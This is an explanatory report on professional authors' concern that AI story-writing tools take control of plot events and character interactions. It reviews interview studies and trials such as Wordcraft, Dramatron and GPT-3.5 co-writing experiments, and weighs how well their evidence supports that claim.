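# Professional authors' concerns about AI writing tools and the loss of control over plot events and character interactions

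## What AI story tools do and what writers object to

AI story tools are programs that plan, draft or rewrite fiction at a writer's request. Some suggest one sentence at a time, while others turn a theme or short outline into a finished story or even a whole book. All run on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Writers object to these tools on many grounds, including pay, the use of their books as training material, and the quality of the prose. This report is about their objection to losing control of the story. A writer who gives a tool an outline has made the large decisions but left most of the story open. The tool's draft then determines what happens in each scene and how the characters treat one another, which many writers regard as the story itself.

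Almost exactly this complaint appears in *SARD* (2024), a study of a tool in which users lay out characters and events as linked boxes on a canvas. Writers had planned the plot and the flow of events but still felt that the resulting text did not express what they had in mind. *Making the Write Connections* (2025), which compares writing software with what writers say they need, reports that AI applications often feel "too independent". In June 2026, *Fabula* (2026), a large study of a tool that works downwards from a story plan, found that writers still wanted control.

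### From a theme to a finished draft

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, which it learns to do by training on an enormous quantity of text. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as producing text that statistically fits a given prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the writer's request and any instructions and story material that the tool adds. Later models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, but they still have to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, and they tend to do so with the sort of thing that usually comes next in such a story.

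A language model can write a short story from a single prompt. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues built a tool that used GPT-3.5 to write a first draft from a plot the writer typed in. The writer then revised the draft, partly by giving the model instructions in a chat window. GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, including both the prompt and the reply, so the researchers advised writers to keep their stories between 1,500 and 2,000 words.

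For anything longer, tools commonly use prompt chaining, which means generating a story in stages and including each stage's output in the next prompt. A typical tool might first prompt the model to turn a theme into an outline, then to turn the outline into a list of scenes. It then prompts the model to write each scene in turn, supplying the outline, the entry for that scene and a summary of the story so far. Current models can take in far more text than GPT-3.5, so length is less of a reason to work in stages than it was, but a writer can still stop between stages to make changes.

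That only works if the writer can see the stages. Some participants in the *SARD* study felt that the tool limited their control by hiding the prompts it used. Chaining also carries forward plot events that the writer didn't ask for. If the model invents a quarrel while listing the scenes, every later prompt includes the quarrel as if the writer had requested it, and the next scene will deal with its consequences.

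Some tools don't produce prose for the page. Park et al. (2025), in *Constella*, describe ready-made text as a predominant trend in co-writing software, and built an alternative for developing connected characters. It generates mini profiles, diaries and comments that the writer has to interpret and rework. The objection applies most to tools that turn a plan into a draft.

### Five levels of decision

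Suppose a writer wants a story about what the living owe the dead, and types a three-line outline into an AI story tool. Ruth comes home to help her father, Anton, close the family hardware shop. They learn that her late mother left a debt. They pay the debt.

The tool returns three competent scenes. In the second, Ruth goes through her father's coat, finds a letter from the lender and accuses him of having known for years. He lies, she shouts, and he walks out. In the third, they make peace and pay. The scenes include everything in the outline, but the writer had pictured the story without a letter or a quarrel. The lender would come in to buy a box of screws and mention the money in passing. Father and daughter would then serve customers until closing time without a word about it, each sparing the other.

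The decisions in this story fall at five levels:

| Level | What it settles | In the shop story | Source of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | What the story is about | What the living owe the dead | Writer |
| Outline | The main developments and their order | A return, a debt, a payment | Writer |
| Plot event | A particular happening, with its participants, place, time and causes | Ruth searches the coat and finds the letter | Model |
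| Character relationship | How two characters stand to each other at a given point | Accuser and liar, until the last scene | Model |
| Wording | The sentences | All three scenes | Model |

Theories of narrative make similar distinctions. *Visual Story-Writing* (Masson, Zhao and Chevalier, 2024) uses the narratologist Mieke Bal's distinction between what happens in a story and how a text tells it. What happens consists of actors, events, times and places. The telling includes the order of narration and the point of view, which the table's last row has to cover along with the sentences. Technical papers break the middle levels down further. *TaleFrame* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a story tool, describes an event by its time, location, details, importance, and links to the events before and after it, and a relationship between characters by its emotion, action, direction, strength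 and course of change. The outline of the shop story leaves nearly all of these unspecified.

The levels also affect one another. A quarrel consists of beats, the smallest units of dramatic action, usually a few lines in which something between the characters changes. If Anton stays silent instead of lying, the relationship is different, even if the event and the outline stay the same. A writer may also care about some levels more than others. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), a study of co-writing with language models, professional writers wanted to do most of the writing themselves, but how much control they needed seemed to vary by stage of the work.

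Writers tend to run together two complaints about AI story tools. The first is that the tool fills gaps in the outline with choices the writer would not have made. This happened with the shop story, whose outline never ruled out a quarrel. Any collaborator who expands three lines into three scenes will make such choices, including a human ghostwriter. The second complaint is that the tool departs from what the writer did specify, as it would if the prompt had said "they never discuss the debt" and the draft still contained a shouting match about it. That is a failure of plan adherence, meaning how closely a text follows the events and relationships the writer laid down. Plan adherence differs from consistency, which is freedom from contradictions within the story. The three scenes about the shop are consistent and adhere to the outline, but they still don't tell the story the writer wanted.

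A more detailed prompt would address the first complaint, but the writer would have to know in advance which details matter, and many writers find that out by drafting. Correcting the draft afterwards is also laborious. Masson and colleagues give the example of a writer who decides to send a cat to a lake instead of a barn. Replacing the word "barn" throughout is not enough, because descriptions and actions that depend on the barn must also change, while the barn itself may have to stay in the story for other characters. A prompt explaining all this may leave it unclear which barn and which cat are meant, and the writer then has to check what the model changed. In the shop story, removing the quarrel means removing the letter, the lie and the reconciliation, and finding a new reason for the last scene.

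Authorial control is the power to decide what a story contains and to have the text reflect that decision. A tool can limit this control by not letting the writer decide or by not following what the writer decided.

### One published version and its sources

The TaleFrame paper, published by Wang and colleagues in December 2025, presents a tool with controls for individual events and relationships. In their review of earlier tools, they write that professional authors have expressed concerns. They say the tools can expand an author's themes and outlines but "often limit control over specific events or detailed entity interactions". An entity here is a character or anything else that plays a role in the story.

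They cite a single interview study for the authors' concerns. Oloff Biermann, Ning Ma and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia interviewed seven hobbyists and 13 professional writers, some of whom worried about losing control and autonomy. The researchers explained in The Next Web (2022) that they showed the writers speculative designs for future AI writers and asked how co-writing with one would change their work. The study is good evidence that the concern exists, but weaker evidence about "these tools", since the writers were responding to imagined ones.

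The more specific claim, about events and interactions, carries a separate citation to three other works.

*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) sets out the consensus of 26 experts on how AI in general should develop. The six challenges are human well-being, responsible design, privacy, design methods, governance, and human-AI interaction. The experts want systems that preserve human agency and keep people in control even where much is automated. A novelist could appeal to that principle, but it is a recommendation and doesn't show what happens to a plot when a tool expands an outline.

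The second work, *VISAR* (Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023), presents a tool for planning argumentative essays, which it expressly distinguishes from narrative. It criticises chat-based text generation for giving users too little control, but as a reason for building the tool, before any testing. Twelve students at one American university then tested the tool by planning essays on topics from a graduate admissions exam. One student worried that its suggestions could take away control of "the writing directions". Two others noticed that when they rearranged the points in their plan, the paragraphs of the draft sometimes stayed in the old order. This is closer to the novelists' complaint, because the text did not follow the writer's plan, but it concerns the order of arguments, and the paper lists it as a usability problem.

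Draxler and colleagues' ghostwriter paper, the last of the three, reports two experiments with postcards. In the first, 30 people recruited online, not selected for being writers, produced postcards from New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one from three AI-written ones, and simply received an AI-written one. Draxler and colleagues then asked them who had been in control of the content and who the text should belong to. The second question measured their sense of ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. People who felt more in control also felt more ownership, though the link was modest. With the method held constant, ten more points of felt control on a 100-point scale went with about two more points of ownership. Participants felt more in control when they could edit a text than when they chose or received one, but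 their sense of ownership did not rise measurably. They felt much less ownership with all three AI methods than when they wrote the postcard themselves. The second experiment, with 96 people, compared an AI ghostwriter with a supposedly human one and gave nobody any say over the text.

These results are relevant to why control matters to writers, and they show that a little control may not produce much sense of ownership. But a postcard has almost no plot, and none of the three cited works tests whether story tools take control of events and relationships away from fiction writers. The cited works therefore give almost no support to the second half of the TaleFrame sentence as a claim about tools.

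The claim could still be true, and better support for it had already been published. The *SARD* study had reported the complaint from people who were planning stories, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had recorded that writers found GPT-3.5 poor at grasping their intent. Wang and colleagues' own consultations do not support the claim. They consulted one professional writer, one doctoral student in literature, and 17 school and college students aged 11 to 23, and they asked the first two what stories are made of, not what authors dislike about software.

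### Which writers, and what kinds of evidence

Professional authors, in this report, are people who publish or sell fiction and drama: novelists, short-story writers, screenwriters, playwrights, and web serialists, who release long stories online chapter by chapter. Creative writing has no licence or standard career, so it is hard to define who counts as a professional, and studies differ. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), from Google, commissioned 13 published professionals. Behrooz, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Holding the Line*, interviewed 37 writers who ranged from amateurs to professionals. Chakrabarty and colleagues refer to professional writers in their summary but "emerging writers" in their title. The reactions of amateurs or students to a tool, whether favourable or not, are weak evidence of how someone with a settled method, a known voice and a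 contract would react.

Interviews can show what writers want to keep for themselves. Trials in which professionals write with a tool can show where it helps or gets in their way, though they usually involve few people and a model that is soon out of date. Tests of language models directly measure how closely a model follows a plan, but not whether a writer would mind the departures. Experiments with finer controls show whether a better interface reduces these departures. Legal and philosophical arguments address whether someone who did not make the detailed choices is still the author. Surveys, contracts and sales figures show what is happening to writers' work and pay, but seldom which feature of the tools is responsible.

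## Interviews about what writers want to decide themselves

Biermann, Ma and Yoon published their interviews, which Wang and colleagues later cited, before ChatGPT existed. The 20 hobbyist and professional writers they interviewed were responding to a design workbook, a collection of sketches of imagined products. In *A Future With AI Writing Companions* (2022), published by UBC Language Sciences at the researchers' university, Yoon describes two kinds of AI companion. One produces a sentence at a time and leaves the writer to decide where the story goes next. The other expands a "seed" idea into a whole paragraph at a click.

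### Three reasons for keeping control

Biermann (2022) reports in his master's thesis, *Writers want AI collaborators to respect their personal values and writing strategies*, that the writers had three main reasons for not letting AI take the lead.

Some writers valued putting ideas into words more than any gain in speed. Yoon reports in UBC Magazine's *Artificial intelligence should collaborate with writers, not threaten jobs* that some wanted the words to be entirely their own, some thought using AI would be "like cheating", and others simply enjoyed the process. These concerns are more about wording than plot, so even a tool that got every event right would deprive these writers of the part they liked.

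Confidence also mattered, because writers would hand over a task only if they trusted the AI with it more than they trusted themselves. They were happy to let it rephrase and proofread, but had little confidence that it could plan the flow of a narrative or invent the backgrounds of key characters. Biermann adds characters and dialogue to the tasks they wanted to keep. This reason applies to plot events and character relationships, but it depends on a low opinion of what AI could do in 2022, and better models would weaken it.

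The remaining reason was that writers expected the controls not to fit the way they work. *TombWriter* (2026), a paper on a co-writing tool, contrasts "plotters", who outline the whole story in advance, with "pantsers", who put characters into a conflict and find out what they do. Stephen King distrusts plotting, and E. L. Doctorow compared writing to driving at night in fog, seeing only as far as the headlights. A pantser has no outline to enter into a tool. If the tool drafts the scenes anyway, it determines what happens before the writer can discover it.

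Planning doesn't remove the difficulty. Nearly nine in ten of the 22 writers who answered the questionnaire for *Making the Write Connections* made some kind of plan before drafting, yet several of them wrote out of order. One starts from a scene they can see vividly, and others skip to the scenes that excite them. A tool that uses prompt chaining usually drafts from the beginning, with each scene building on the last, but someone who starts with the ninth scene needs a way to keep that scene unchanged and make the first eight lead up to it.

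### Professionals who welcome AI drafting and professionals who resist it

In UBC Science's *Storytellers want AI writers to respect their personal values and writing strategies* (2022), Biermann says that professionals who want to be productive "welcome AI to do the writing for them" so that they can earn more. But he also says he was most surprised that even some professionals seemed "very resistant to AI-induced productivity across the board". He had expected writers to want productivity above all else.

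The two remarks are compatible, because the first concerns only professionals who want output. The study included 13 professionals, though, so either group may have been a handful of people. Yoon's explanation in the UBC Language Sciences article is that some professionals are in a position to put prolific writing ahead of meaningful writing. If so, the difference depends more on the purpose of the writing than on professional status. A web serialist with a chapter due every day and a novelist who takes five years over a book both write for a living, but they could easily give opposite answers.

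Yoon also says that none of the 20 writers wanted to hand over to AI ideation, the work of deciding what to write. Several professionals would have planned the story themselves and left the "translation" to AI. The term comes from Flower and Hayes's model, which divides writing into planning, translating ideas into words, and revising.

That division doesn't make clear where the middle levels of a story belong. The writer of the hardware shop story planned a return, a debt and a payment, but the letter in the coat and the quarrel over it appeared while the software was supposedly just putting the plan into words. A professional who offers to hand over translation may mean only the sentences or everything below the outline, and the model has no separate term for the second. The 2022 interviews are therefore clearer about themes and wording than about plot events.

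UBC Computer Science's *AI writing* (2022) reports that even professionals who were open to AI drafting wanted at least to be the editor, with the final say on the finished text. That would let a writer cut a quarrel between characters, but someone would still have to invent what happens instead. Park et al. describe a more active kind of control, in which writers treat generated text as raw material to shape for themselves.

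Later interviews differ on which stage of the work writers most want to control. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports interviews with 15 writers from various fields. Academics and others who cared mainly about content wanted to own the planning, while creative writers cared more about controlling the wording and revision. Biermann's output-minded professionals said nearly the opposite. However, "creative writer" is a broad category. Choosing words may be most of a poet's work, but this is seldom true for someone writing a long series of thrillers.

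Writers reacting to an imagined tool can say whether they would want it to fill the gaps in their plan, but they also can't find out how often it would ignore the plan or how long it would take to correct the draft. There are still good reasons to use imagined tools. Holopainen, Huang and colleagues built five workshops around a fictional system that could generate any literary work, to avoid "abstract guesswork". Behrooz and colleagues likewise showed their 37 interviewees static sketches, which deliberately depicted kinds of help other than generating story passages from prompts.

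Biermann later studied working software, though with a different group. He led the design of two AI tools for user-experience scenarios, the short narratives that designers write about someone using a product. The designers who tried them put productivity first and liked both tools. More control gave them a stronger sense of ownership and more satisfaction, but also more work. Designers writing scenarios at work probably don't share a novelist's attachment to the prose, but a novelist would face the extra work too.

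### What regular users keep for themselves

By late 2023, some writers had used AI for months or years. In *From Pen to Prompt*, Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them for 90 minutes each, spending about a third of that time watching them work on a current project. The group included novelists, short-story writers, poets, essayists and lyricists. Some used chatbots, and others used story tools such as Novelcrafter, which can expand a short scene description into prose.

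Guo and colleagues identified four values that these writers were trying to protect: authenticity (sounding like themselves), ownership and control, creativity, and craftsmanship. Writers with the same values made different choices about what to let AI do. Six of the 18 wrote all the text themselves and used AI for things like research and feedback. Four worked with it closely, sentence by sentence, and five generated whole scenes or chapters and then revised them. AI use also varied by genre. Poets tended to treat the output as material to rework, fiction writers used AI more to get things done, and personal essayists mostly refused to use generated text.

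Four of the novelists relied on writing for income, and all four were working on romance novels when the researchers watched them.

| Novelist | Work given to AI | What the novelist keeps |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | Ideas, outlines, character templates, chapter plans, prose, editing | The premise |
| P10 | Ideas, prose, editing, proofreading | Characters and storylines |
| P12 | Ideas, outlines, character profiles, prose, feedback | The decision making, in P12's view |
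| P14 | Ideas, outlines, long passages, editing, marketing | Direction, and approval of every word |

All four use AI for ideas and three use it for outlines, although nobody in the 2022 study wanted to hand ideation over to AI. The two groups are different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that writers who don't want to hand over ideation can still accept a good deal of help with it. A novelist who asks for suggestions and rejects most of them may not feel that they have handed anything over.

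P10 comes up with the characters and storylines and has the AI "flesh that stuff out". P10 is content with this, although it is very close to the arrangement other writers complain about, in which the author supplies the outline and the tool supplies the scenes.

P2 had a worse experience after letting the AI create the main plot of a book in a new genre to speed up the work. The book felt less like their own, and P2 used less AI on the next project. But P2 did not mind AI-written prose in a story based on their own premise, saying "AI wrote them, but I feel ownership of the idea". This is the study's best evidence that giving up control of the plot can matter more to a novelist than giving up control of the sentences. However, it is one person's experience, and Guo and colleagues describe the problem more generally as handing over too much to the AI, so the plot may not have been the whole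 cause.

In another case, a writer felt in control of the work but did not take full credit for it. P7, who was writing a fantasy novel, has carpal tunnel syndrome and uses AI to generate first drafts. P7 described themselves as a "strict director" with a vision to reach, but credited the AI with 30 to 35 percent of the result, partly because it imitated P7's style so well. A tool that imitates a writer's style more closely could therefore leave the writer feeling less like the author.

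Whether the writers used AI depended largely on how much they had already decided. When they had a clear vision, they often preferred to write the passage themselves. When they didn't, they used AI to explore, and even bad output could help by showing them what they did not want. This helps to explain why the same writer can enjoy one AI plot twist and resent another. If the AI invents a quarrel, a writer with no second scene in mind may find it useful, but one who has already pictured two people serving customers in silence will find it intrusive.

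Steering the tool towards a clear vision takes effort that some writers would rather spend on writing. P1, a published novelist working on a thriller, considered spending a year learning to write "really exact beats", the short scene descriptions from which a tool generates prose, but decided "I'd just rather write." *Preserving Writer Values in AI Writing Assistance Tools* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar effort in preliminary interviews with eight regular users. Many put considerable work into repeated prompting and rejected text that departed from their vision for the plot or characters. One said that to get the events they wanted, "I have to physically go in and guide it." Several remarks from this preliminary study reappear in the larger one, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

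The regular users' choices also don't fully match what Biermann found about confidence. They often gave AI the parts they found tedious, whether or not they were good at them. Some experienced genre novelists used it for work they could do well, while some hobbyist essayists didn't use it for things they struggled with because they were afraid of losing their voice. If that pattern is common, writers won't hand over every task that models become better at.

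Guo and colleagues present these habits partly as a response to the writer Ted Chiang, who argues that a prompt contains too few choices to make art. Their interviewees made many further choices after the prompt. But the researchers recruited through AI forums, university writing lists and personal introductions, and deliberately left out people who don't use AI. The study shows that some novelists have found a way of working with AI that they accept, but it can't show how many others tried and gave up.

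### Statements about plot and characters

Much of writers' criticism of AI is unrelated to control over plot and characters. One participant in the study behind *Script2Screen* (2025), a tool that lets scriptwriters see and hear their dialogue performed, complained about style, saying they could always tell when a text was AI-generated. Other writers object to companies training models on their books, or fear for their income. These may be stronger reasons to refuse the tools, but they would remain even if a tool followed every instruction perfectly.

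The most direct statement about plot comes from a questionnaire respondent in *Making the Write Connections*, who said that using AI for ideas took away the pleasure of imagining each character's fate. An AI that proposed excellent events would spoil that pleasure just as much, and a button for rejecting them would not restore it.

The questionnaire was open to anyone who called themselves a creative writer, and ten of the 22 respondents were under 25. A public appeal brought in more than 400 responses, but only four were left after the researchers removed incomplete answers and AI-generated text, so they turned to private writing groups. The researchers also collected posts from a large Reddit forum for writers, where opinion was more mixed. Some users enjoyed building fictional worlds with ChatGPT, and one had used it to develop a plotline they were excited to flesh out.

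*Precarity and solidarity*, by Lamb, Brown and Grossman, reports a written survey from May 2024 of 137 people who had at some time been paid for prose fiction. The researchers concentrated on the 54 who were both queer and disabled, and closely analysed the written answers of 16 of them. These writers found the joy of writing in making deliberate and often difficult decisions. They called AI text soulless because nobody had meant anything by it. Several said they would not use AI even if it made them faster and raised no serious ethical problems.

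One of them, Writer K, gave two of Biermann's reasons in a single answer. K said that AI could not do any part of the job better than K could, and that even if it could, K would not buy "a machine that would eat my ice cream for me". Better models might change the first reason, but the second has nothing to do with quality. Neither reason is specific to plot, and K's objection seems to cover every level of the work.

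Only three of the 54 writers had ever used generative AI. Lamb and colleagues recruited through writers' chat groups and the social network Bluesky, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted more polarised opinions than a random sample would. Guo and colleagues interviewed committed users during the same months. Together, the two studies describe writers at both extremes well but give very little idea of how many fall in between.

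Screenwriters appear less often in this research. An expert scriptwriter who tried *Script2Screen* liked it because it wasn't meant to write for them, and said that the people behind most such programs are surprised to learn that writers don't want that. The scriptwriter was talking to the researchers who had built the tool, so politeness may have influenced the praise, but it is less likely to explain the criticism of other programs.

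Approval of AI help with plot and characters is easy to find in more recent accounts. One participant in the study for *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) already used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check stories for weaknesses in the plot and character arcs. Another had built the world of a book with AI, asking it for detailed explanations of what each chapter would explore and for ways to let the two main characters feel awe, curiosity and patience. The first writer still made every decision, while the second let AI influence what happens and how the characters respond, and reported this without complaint. The study's participants ranged from experienced writers to people who mostly used AI for emails, so their approval is weak evidence of what professionals think.

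In *What Writers Who Use AI Want You to Know*, Entis (2026) interviews five professionals who discuss their methods under their own names. One of them, the journalist Alexandra Samuel, was writing a book about neurodiversity and work, so she had an argument to control rather than a plot. She had a detailed outline but was stuck on the drafting. She gave ChatGPT the day's pages and had it interview her while she walked. After answering its questions for 40 minutes, she knew where the chapter was going.

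## Early trials in which professionals wrote with AI, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, four teams of researchers asked trained writers to produce stories or scripts with working AI tools. The trials record what happened when writers arrived with a story of their own, and the researchers tried to explain what went wrong. Some of those explanations no longer apply, and because the tools' models are obsolete, the trials don't show how well current software writes.

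### Google's Wordcraft workshop

Wordcraft was a text editor that Google researchers built around LaMDA, one of the company's language models. Writers could press buttons to get a story idea, continue the text from the cursor, or expand, replace or rewrite a selected passage. They could also type their own requests or talk to a chatbot. Each button produced several suggestions, and nothing entered the story until the writer chose one.

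The researchers illustrate the buttons with a story about a fairy who flutters around a data centre, peering into hard drives. The continuation button gives her a mission to retrieve the last surviving copy of a piece of software. When the writer selects the word "software" and asks for more, it becomes an old computer game called Oregon Trail. The model generated both the quest and its object from the writer's sentence about a fairy.

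For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, the researchers gave 13 published writers eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, a normal deadline for a commission of that length. The group included the novelists Robin Sloan and Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, the fantasy and science-fiction writer Ken Liu, and several poets and game designers. Google paid them but did not tell them how to use the tool or how much of its text to keep. Each writer kept a journal and gave two 45-minute interviews, one at the start and one after submitting the story.

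In the first interviews, many of the writers said they hoped for a brainstorming partner but did not want to "offload the creative process", as the comedy writer Jamie Brew put it. Five challenged themselves to build a story largely out of generated text. Others, including Liu, took ideas and a few phrases from Wordcraft and wrote most of the story themselves. Sloan allowed generated text only in certain sections, which kept him from giving up too much control.

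Writers who treated Wordcraft as a co-writer said they had to give up control of the narrative because its suggestions rarely followed their agenda. Sloan, Wijeratne and Aaron Winslow, who writes fiction and games, each started with a story in mind, dropped it, and wrote the one the suggestions kept leading to. Wordcraft had not overwritten anything, and they could have refused every suggestion. But writers often complained that it took dozens of suggestions to find a good one, and a writer tired of refusing may find it easier to change the story.

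Wijeratne's premise used a stock element of fantasy, a nondescript town where heroes are born, but deliberately departed from the genre by making the heroes cartographers and builders. Wordcraft kept returning the story to a warrior fighting off invaders. Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas wanted to write a lesbian romance, and the tool kept suggesting that she add a man or have the women talk about friendship. These suggestions would have changed who took part in the plot and replaced the relationship on which the story rested. Both writers had specified the point in question, and Wordcraft failed to follow their plans. Wole Talabi had the other complaint, about how the tool filled in details a writer left open. When he didn't specify a character's gender, Wordcraft tended to produce a male voice.

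Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story. To make LaMDA carry out a task, the researchers began each prompt with several worked examples, each consisting of a line of fiction, a request to describe something in it, and a suitable reply. The examples for several buttons contained the name Sarah, and the model copied it. The researchers had also written the examples with fantasy in mind, which made the tool better at fantasy than at other genres. The writers could not see the examples, and those who knew something about language models repeatedly asked for a way to read and edit the full prompt.

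All 13 writers complained that the model had little or no understanding of their stories, and the problem worsened as a story got longer. This version of LaMDA could process at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, and the worked examples in the prompt took up part of that. When the story and examples together exceeded the limit, the software cut parts of the prompt. A finished story of the commissioned length could never fit, so the model might continue a plot without having received its beginning. Winslow found plot outlines especially hard to work on and blamed the tool's small memory.

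The limit can't explain the warriors, since a premise about cartographers takes up only a sentence or two. The researchers attribute them to LaMDA's training. LaMDA had learned from both good and bad writing, so it favored whatever is common on the internet, and nothing in its training gave it a goal for the whole story. Google had also trained LaMDA further on conversations that human raters had judged safe and sensible. The poet Michelle Taransky noticed that the software seemed very reluctant to produce people doing mean things, a drawback in a tool for writing fiction. The researchers admit, however, that they could not easily separate the model's faults from the interface's, which Google engineers had designed with little advice from writers.

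Some writers enjoyed being led. Winslow, who had abandoned a planned story, wrote that he had more fun and came up with more original work when he let Wordcraft guide him than when he asked it to help with ideas he already had. Liu treated the work like improvised theatre, accepting a suggestion with "Yes, and ..." and building on it, which forced him down routes he had not thought of exploring. Joseph Mosconi, a poet, preferred smaller and older models to LaMDA because they made more mistakes, and he thought the mistakes were the interesting part.

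These writers were producing short pieces for an online magazine of human-AI stories. They were freer to follow a suggestion wherever it led than a novelist halfway through a series, because they had no earlier volumes to match and no outline that an editor had already approved. Even with that freedom, none of the 13 found Wordcraft entirely suitable for what they wanted to do.

### Dramatron and the order of decisions

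Wordcraft worked mainly from the text already on the page, whereas Dramatron, which Piotr Mirowski and colleagues built at DeepMind, started with a plan and worked down to the details. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022) presents Dramatron as a workaround for language models' poor coherence over long texts. The model it used could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far too few for a full script, so Dramatron used prompt chaining.

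The writer began with a log line, the very short summary that screenwriters use to pitch a film. Dramatron used it to generate a title, then a cast of characters with descriptions, a scene-by-scene plot outline, descriptions of the locations and the dialogue for each scene. At every stage the writer could edit the result, ask for another version or let the system continue. The writer of the hardware shop story could have seen the letter in the coat in the outline and deleted it before any dialogue depended on it.

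Fifteen theatre and film professionals each co-wrote a script with Dramatron in a session of about two hours. They liked being able to work on the arc of the story and saw the output as a source of inspiration and material. They were less happy with the characters, who often lacked a convincing motive. They also found gaps in the plot's logic and little subtext in the dialogue.

Another complaint was that characters and context did not carry over from one scene to the next. Dramatron's design made this likely, because it generated each scene's dialogue from the plan without using the dialogue it had already produced. If Anton's lie appeared only in the dialogue of the second scene, it would be missing from the input used to generate the third. Prompt chaining kept the outline coherent but lost changes in a relationship that the outline did not include.

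The participants edited the plot outline less than anything else Dramatron generated. They may have been satisfied with it, but they also had little reason to insist on a particular plot, since they were trying out an unfamiliar tool for two hours on a script that nobody had commissioned. In *TombWriter*'s summary of the trial, the writers felt low ownership of the scripts and saw them as "provocations" to further work. They felt this way even though they could change the output at every stage.

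Some of the playwrights objected to the order of Dramatron's stages, which began with a log line. Log lines are more common in film than in theatre, and a playwright may begin with a voice or an exchange between two people and find the plot much later. Users could revise any decision, but Dramatron's designers had already chosen which one came first.

### Seven months with playwrights

Two hours may be too short to learn how to get good results from a tool. In *Roleplay with Large Language Model-Based Characters*, a workshop paper from June 2024, Grigis and De Angeli look back on their much longer study. Professional playwrights spent seven months trying to write a theatre script with commercial language models, and the researchers then analysed seven interviews with them.

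The playwrights enjoyed the experience and found the models useful for brainstorming and editing, but they considered them unsuitable for writing plays. A major obstacle was that the models were politically cautious, avoiding any language that might offend and refusing to engage with taboos or conflict. Conflict is the core of drama, so this ruled out much more than a few risky scenes. The playwrights needed characters to hurt one another, but the models tended to make them get along. The software's defaults also determined how characters treated each other in the hardware shop story, where the tool added a quarrel that the writer didn't want.

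The playwrights worked out by trial and error how to get something useful from the models. They often ended up using role play, telling the model to be one of the characters and then talking to it. Grigis and De Angeli report that the writers sometimes ignored the models' clumsiness and caution and sometimes played with these traits, and that the conversations gave them ideas. Role play also leaves the playwright in control of the script, because what a character says in the chat doesn't become an event in the play until someone writes it in.

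The models' unpredictability and speed sometimes helped the playwrights' creativity and sometimes hindered it. Although they used AI throughout the project, according to *TombWriter* they maintained that "the creative effort was uniquely their own". That is a much stronger sense of ownership than the Dramatron participants reported. One likely reason is that the playwrights took so little from the models. Most of them eventually rejected the technology for playwriting. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for this after seven months than it would be after two hours, although the researchers note that the participants' digital skills may have affected how well the models worked for them.

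### Emerging writers and GPT-3.5

Of the four trials, the one by Chakrabarty and colleagues has the most detailed record, because their software saved every instruction and every reply. They recruited 17 students from five highly ranked American master's programmes in creative writing. Some were about to submit a first novella for publication, and others had taught workshops or received nominations for the Pushcart Prize, an American award for work from small presses. Between February and July 2023 the students wrote 30 stories, with three hours and $90 for each. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 because it was faster and cost about a thirtieth as much, so the writers' complaints were not about the best model available at the time.

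In half of the stories, the writer kept less than 35 percent of GPT-3.5's first draft, measured by how much of its wording survived in the same order. Writers used the most of the chatbot's replies when they had asked for something small, such as a better name than Suzanne. Of the ten replies they used least, seven were responses to requests about planning, including one for reasons a dog and its owner might become estranged.

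These figures measure only wording, though, so they can understate a model's influence on the plot. If a model invents a quarrel and the writer rewrites every sentence of it, almost none of the model's text counts as kept, even though the quarrel is still in the story.

Most of the writers reported having at least as much control as the AI. The survey measured "control/ownership" as a single thing, so it can't show whether anyone had one without the other. One writer who felt that the AI had more control often went along with its narrative because getting back into the story to edit was unpleasant and prompting the AI again felt more natural. Sloan, Wijeratne and Winslow may have drifted away from their own stories in much the same way. Another writer, NM, said it mostly felt like "fighting against the AI to produce what I wanted".

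NM's exchanges with GPT-3.5 illustrate the conflict over plot. In a story about four friends making an art exhibition, the model had them overcome their differences and proudly show the result. NM called this moralistic and asked for something cynical. The model then had two of the friends get drunk and sleep together, but one of them immediately regretted putting the friendship at risk. When NM asked for more detail about the sex, the model refused.

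Other writers corrected smaller details that affected the whole story. In one story, an alligator had attacked a character, and GPT-3.5 gave the animal a look of sadness, as though it regretted the attack. The writer asked for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Another writer deleted the end of a story about Ellen, a mother with paranoid delusions, and explained to the model that she was supposed to be loving but deluded, and must not turn out to be right about the end of the world. If Ellen were right, her worried daughter would have misjudged her all along, and that one plot event would reverse their relationship.

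Several participants complained that the model's stories ended happily or with a lesson. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of this to safety training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust what it produces. Fred Kempner, who credited ChatGPT as the co-author of a play, similarly told The Dramatist (2023) that its dialogue always headed for a happy resolution and that he had to work hard to get a tragic ending from it.

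One participant, ES, found that the model did better the more detail it received, and several writers became good at steering it. But NM said that it still wrote clichés even when given an elaborate plot.

### Which complaints depended on the old models

Complaints about memory are largely out of date. The models in these trials had limits of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so they often could not process the whole story, let alone a detailed plan as well. Current models can process an entire novel, so a tool can now take account of what Anton said in the previous scene. A model may still depart from a plan it has been given, and this would need to be tested on recent models.

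Leaks like Sarah are also mostly a thing of the past. Modern chat models can usually carry out a writing task from a plain instruction, so tools have less need for worked examples, which can leak into the story. But participants in the *SARD* study were still complaining in 2024 that the prompt was hidden. Better models don't solve this problem, because the tool's designers decide whether to show the prompt.

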